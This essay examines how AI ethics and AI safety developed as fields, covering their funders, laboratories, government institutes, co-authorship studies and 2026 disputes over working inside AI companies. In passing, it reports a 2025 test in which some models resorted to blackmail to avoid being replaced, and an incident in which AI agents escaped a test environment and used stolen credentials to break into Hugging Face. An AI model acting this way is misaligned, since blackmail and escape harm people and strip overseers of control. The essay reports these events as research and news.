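Reorganizations have continued, and on a larger scale. Google's *Building for our AI future* records that in April 2024 the company moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where it builds its models. In August 2026 Google was preparing to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in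 DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The two moves may not have involved the same people. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access. That fear is reasonable, because the ethics workers of 2023 often could not get the data or test versions they needed from product teams.

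### Did they have sufficient resources?

The ethics workers met DiMaggio's condition about interests, but it is less clear whether they had sufficient resources. They had expertise (24 of the 25 people in the first study held graduate degrees) and contacts across their companies. But they had little authority or money, and many had little job security. Ali and colleagues quote DiMaggio's definition without asking whether their interviewees' resources were sufficient.

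The advocates mostly did not meet the condition for decisions about what a company sells. They described their lack of authority and budget separately from the outcome of any particular dispute, so this judgment does not depend on knowing that they failed. Some did meet the condition for smaller changes, such as a compulsory review before release, usually by borrowing a senior manager's authority. The law was another source of power, and one interviewee in the second study said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives.

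The Canadian AIDS advocates had little money either, yet they changed how a whole industry consulted patients. The difference seems to be who controlled their subject position. Roberts and Turner spoke for patients whose cooperation the drug companies needed, and no drug company could dismiss them. An ethics worker's employer controls the position and can move it to another department or abolish it. The workers were also poorly organized, and Ali and colleagues warn against relying on individuals instead of collective action. These workers were trying to act as institutional entrepreneurs, but they had less power to do so than the term suggests.

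Ali and colleagues call ethics washing too simple an interpretation of this evidence, because individuals did get some changes made, if inconsistently. Their article gives few details of such changes, but Ahlawat and colleagues describe one. An ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers in a generative AI product. The product team kept the disputed feature, which it saw as a selling point, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

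The critics are talking about why companies create these jobs, so a compromise like this does not refute them. A company may create a job for show and still hire someone who makes good use of it. A few successes show that the work achieves something, but not that it achieves much. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a better measure, which companies could collect themselves: how often they approve a product change that pushes a bias metric past its threshold.

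## How AI safety became a field: founders, funders, laboratories and governments

AI safety began outside the companies whose products now concern its researchers. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI and turned to the dangers around 2005, the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Both groups feared that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody could then stop it. They had a few researchers, little money and no say in what any company built.

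A public dataset compiled in 2026 lists 323 documented events in the field from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler warns that the counts reflect the effort put into collecting them, especially for recent years, where the search was far more detailed. Work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the earlier figure represents only six of nine events. The dataset also dates MIRI's founding to 2005, which leaves out its first five years and its original purpose.

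### Money, recruits and a meeting in Puerto Rico

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico. It brought people worried about advanced AI together with academic computer scientists and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Thousands of people eventually signed an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point, and it fits the term "field-configuring event" well. Afterwards a computer scientist could apply for a grant to study the subject and point to senior colleagues who took it seriously. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also contributed to this change, having brought the subject to a wide audience six months earlier.

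Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, soon became the main donor. Its yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. But $30 million of the 2017 total was one grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and it came with a seat on OpenAI's board. According to *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026), the grant may have exceeded all other spending on technical safety at the time. Open Philanthropy also funded people outside the AI companies, giving $5.6 million for Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley in 2016 and $55 million for a policy institute at Georgetown University in 2019.

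Donors also paid for recruitment. Career advisers steered students towards AI safety, and training programs such as MATS paired newcomers with established researchers for a few months. Many trainees have come to want a mentor at a leading laboratory, and Douglas has heard of people who apply to safety fellowships mainly to get a laboratory job quickly. If that is common, charitable donors are paying to train staff for some of the world's richest companies.

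Relying on a few donors was risky. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022. In the dataset, $18.7 million is traceable to named AI safety grants before FTX collapsed that November. Some recipients had to return money.

### Laboratories and governments

OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees) both made safety part of their stated purpose. No nonprofit could match the salaries, computing power and access to the newest models that they could offer researchers. Anthropic has more connections than any other organization in the dataset. Even so, the dataset probably understates the laboratories' role, because its $764 million total covers grants but not companies' spending on their own safety teams.

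A company can also take these resources back. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI disbanded it.

Governments became heavily involved in AI safety in November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models. The institutes gave the field a new subject position, the state tester, which a company could not abolish by reorganizing. Like other field-configuring events, the summit also left people out. Trade unions, rights groups and others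 complained in an open letter that the organizers had excluded the communities AI already affected.

The British institute and the taskforce that preceded it account for about $159 million in the dataset. Canada's institute has $36.5 million, Australia's $19.7 million and the United States' only $10 million. Since 2023 public money has made the field much less dependent on one donor.

Both institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with regulation that held innovators back.

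In Britain, the renaming changed the institute's emphasis more than its work. After it, the institute started a fund for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Government testing of advanced models therefore continued after the word "safety" had lost its political appeal. AI ethics lost more, because the British government had explicitly excluded one of the field's main concerns from the institute's remit.

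### Did the laboratories replace the founders?

Some of the history of AI safety fits Hardy and Maguire's prediction that dominant organizations absorb what outsiders start. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. MIRI gave up most of its technical research the same year to work on communications and policy. Its mathematical study of idealized agents had lost ground to experiments on real models, which are easiest to do inside a large laboratory.

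But the laboratories did not push these organizations out. The Oxford institute closed after years of conflict with the university's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring. MIRI had concluded that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time and that governments needed to stop the AI race instead.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are all younger than MIRI and drew staff, early investors or donations from the same circles. Peter Thiel, who had given money to MIRI, was also an early investor in DeepMind. The laboratories were therefore unlike the big American broadcasters, an old establishment that took over a newcomer's idea. Google fits the prediction of such a takeover better, since it was already dominant in its industry when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

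New outsiders also keep appearing. The dataset has 24 organizations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, and many are small groups that specialize in testing models or examining how they work. That number is inflated because the search covered recent years more carefully, but it would still be hard to say that a few laboratories have closed the field to others. The prediction is about right on who gained the most influence but largely wrong on how they gained it.

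### A community of belief or a meeting place

Researchers who study AI safety disagree about what holds the field together. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Two of the colleagues, Amy Winecoff and Archana Ahlawat, also worked on *Minimum Viable Ethics*. The article appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications, as Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

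Ahmed and colleagues trace the community's beliefs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and to the study of threats to humanity's survival. They identify four activities that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Each supports the others. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, follow the forums and career advice into a job at an AI company, and then use the forums to decide which research matters. Prizes reward improvements to the community's arguments. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that substantially changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

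The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). At Open Philanthropy, he came to lead a team that examined the beliefs behind its grants. An early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team published long reports so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff could follow their reasoning and tell them where it went wrong, though Carlsmith acknowledges that they expected few people to do so.

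A community like this can move quickly because it doesn't wait for universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers avoided academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

The other interpretation gives shared belief a smaller role. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments trade with one another. The first of its three studies examines experiments that make a speculative danger observable. In a 2025 test of this kind, Anthropic gave sixteen models control of email at fictional companies, and some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The second study maps who publishes with whom, and finds that people with both academic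 and company credentials connect academia and industry. The third examines job advertisements, in which employers have to describe an expert in work that nobody has clearly defined. The paper argues that this vagueness is useful because it lets people and organizations with different aims cooperate.

Each interpretation partly reflects its source material. The community runs its own forums and prizes, so a study of them will tend to find a community. The experiments and publications in the conference paper were chosen deliberately, and job advertisements naturally show organizations looking for people across boundaries. "Epistemic community" seems the better description of the years before 2023, when a few donors and forums could reach almost everyone in the field. Since then, governments and large companies have hired many people who may never have read the forums. Some of the dangers are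 also no longer speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### The distance from AI ethics

The AI safety and AI ethics communities both criticize how companies develop AI, but their members often distrust each other. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention away from people AI already harms. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are too general for an engineer to build into a model. The first disagreement is about priorities and the second is about what can be done, so evidence that the future risk is real would not settle both.

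*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) measures the separation between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the other 9.5% as mixed. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one camp.

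The 83.1% figure is less decisive than it seems because it provides little information about mixed authors, who used the vocabulary of both camps. They made up 51.0% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers. The paper reports that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties were within their own group. These figures yield 83.1% only if every tie counted is between two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. The calculation must therefore have left out the mixed authors or put each of them on one side.

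Other measurements show a smaller separation. When paired across the two fields, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, compared with 52.9% under shuffled labels. Roytburg and Miller take the 58.0% figure as a sign that contact is fragile, but the shuffled result shows that most of this dependence comes from a few very prolific authors and would exist without any divide.

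The study leaves out preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. This omission affects safety more than ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that new safety research often appears first in preprints and blogs. Safety researchers who skip conferences probably work with ethics researchers even less than those who attend, so the study may understate the divide.

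Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two camps write about rather than who writes with whom. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers with risks that more capable systems might bring. Both groups worried about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the camps work together on such problems without first settling their moral disagreement. That seems realistic, since safety and ethics researchers can both want to know why a model gave an answer, even if they fear different consequences.

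### Working inside the laboratories, or leaving

The sharpest dispute within AI safety in 2026 was about whether to work for AI companies. In late August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the outside evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. On 9 September, another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and warned of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to the risk then surged and heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation probably contributed, but the break-in at Hugging Face had already given people a concrete reason to worry.

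A month later, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems could still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believed the three were dismissed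 for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about confidential material while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

On 8 October, the day before OpenAI's statement, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that safety work inside these companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes gave way to the aim of making the next model easier to release. Bengio has a stake in the argument, because he also invited readers to join efforts like LawZero, his own nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. That funding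 does strengthen his case in one respect, since people who leave now have somewhere well funded to go.

Bengio also concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best argument for staying. Someone inside can test an unreleased model or object to a launch before it happens. Many who stay also believe that the race will continue without them and that it is better with careful people in it. Some insiders seem to have influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading a revolt within their own companies.

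The belief that the race cannot be stopped is the weakest part of the case for staying. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, who posts as So8res (2026), leaves open whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a company that treats the race as inevitable must also campaign to end it.

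Money and status, rather than personal conviction, may decide where people work. Douglas argues that they pull the field towards the "inside game" of building trust with laboratories and away from the "outside game" of public pressure. He says that Coefficient Giving has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that junior researchers hesitate to criticize companies that might hire them. He also understands that Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organizations, withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI was too confrontational. Much of this is his impression or hearsay, though Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board and Carlsmith's move to Anthropic fit his argument. He expects new donations from Anthropic employees and OpenAI's foundation to pull the field further towards the inside game.

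The two strategies also depend on each other. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access and OpenAI employees talked to it. If every employee who cared about safety followed Bengio's advice, outside investigators would have fewer people to ask. Staying will also be less useful if employees come to believe they can lose their jobs for talking to investigators.
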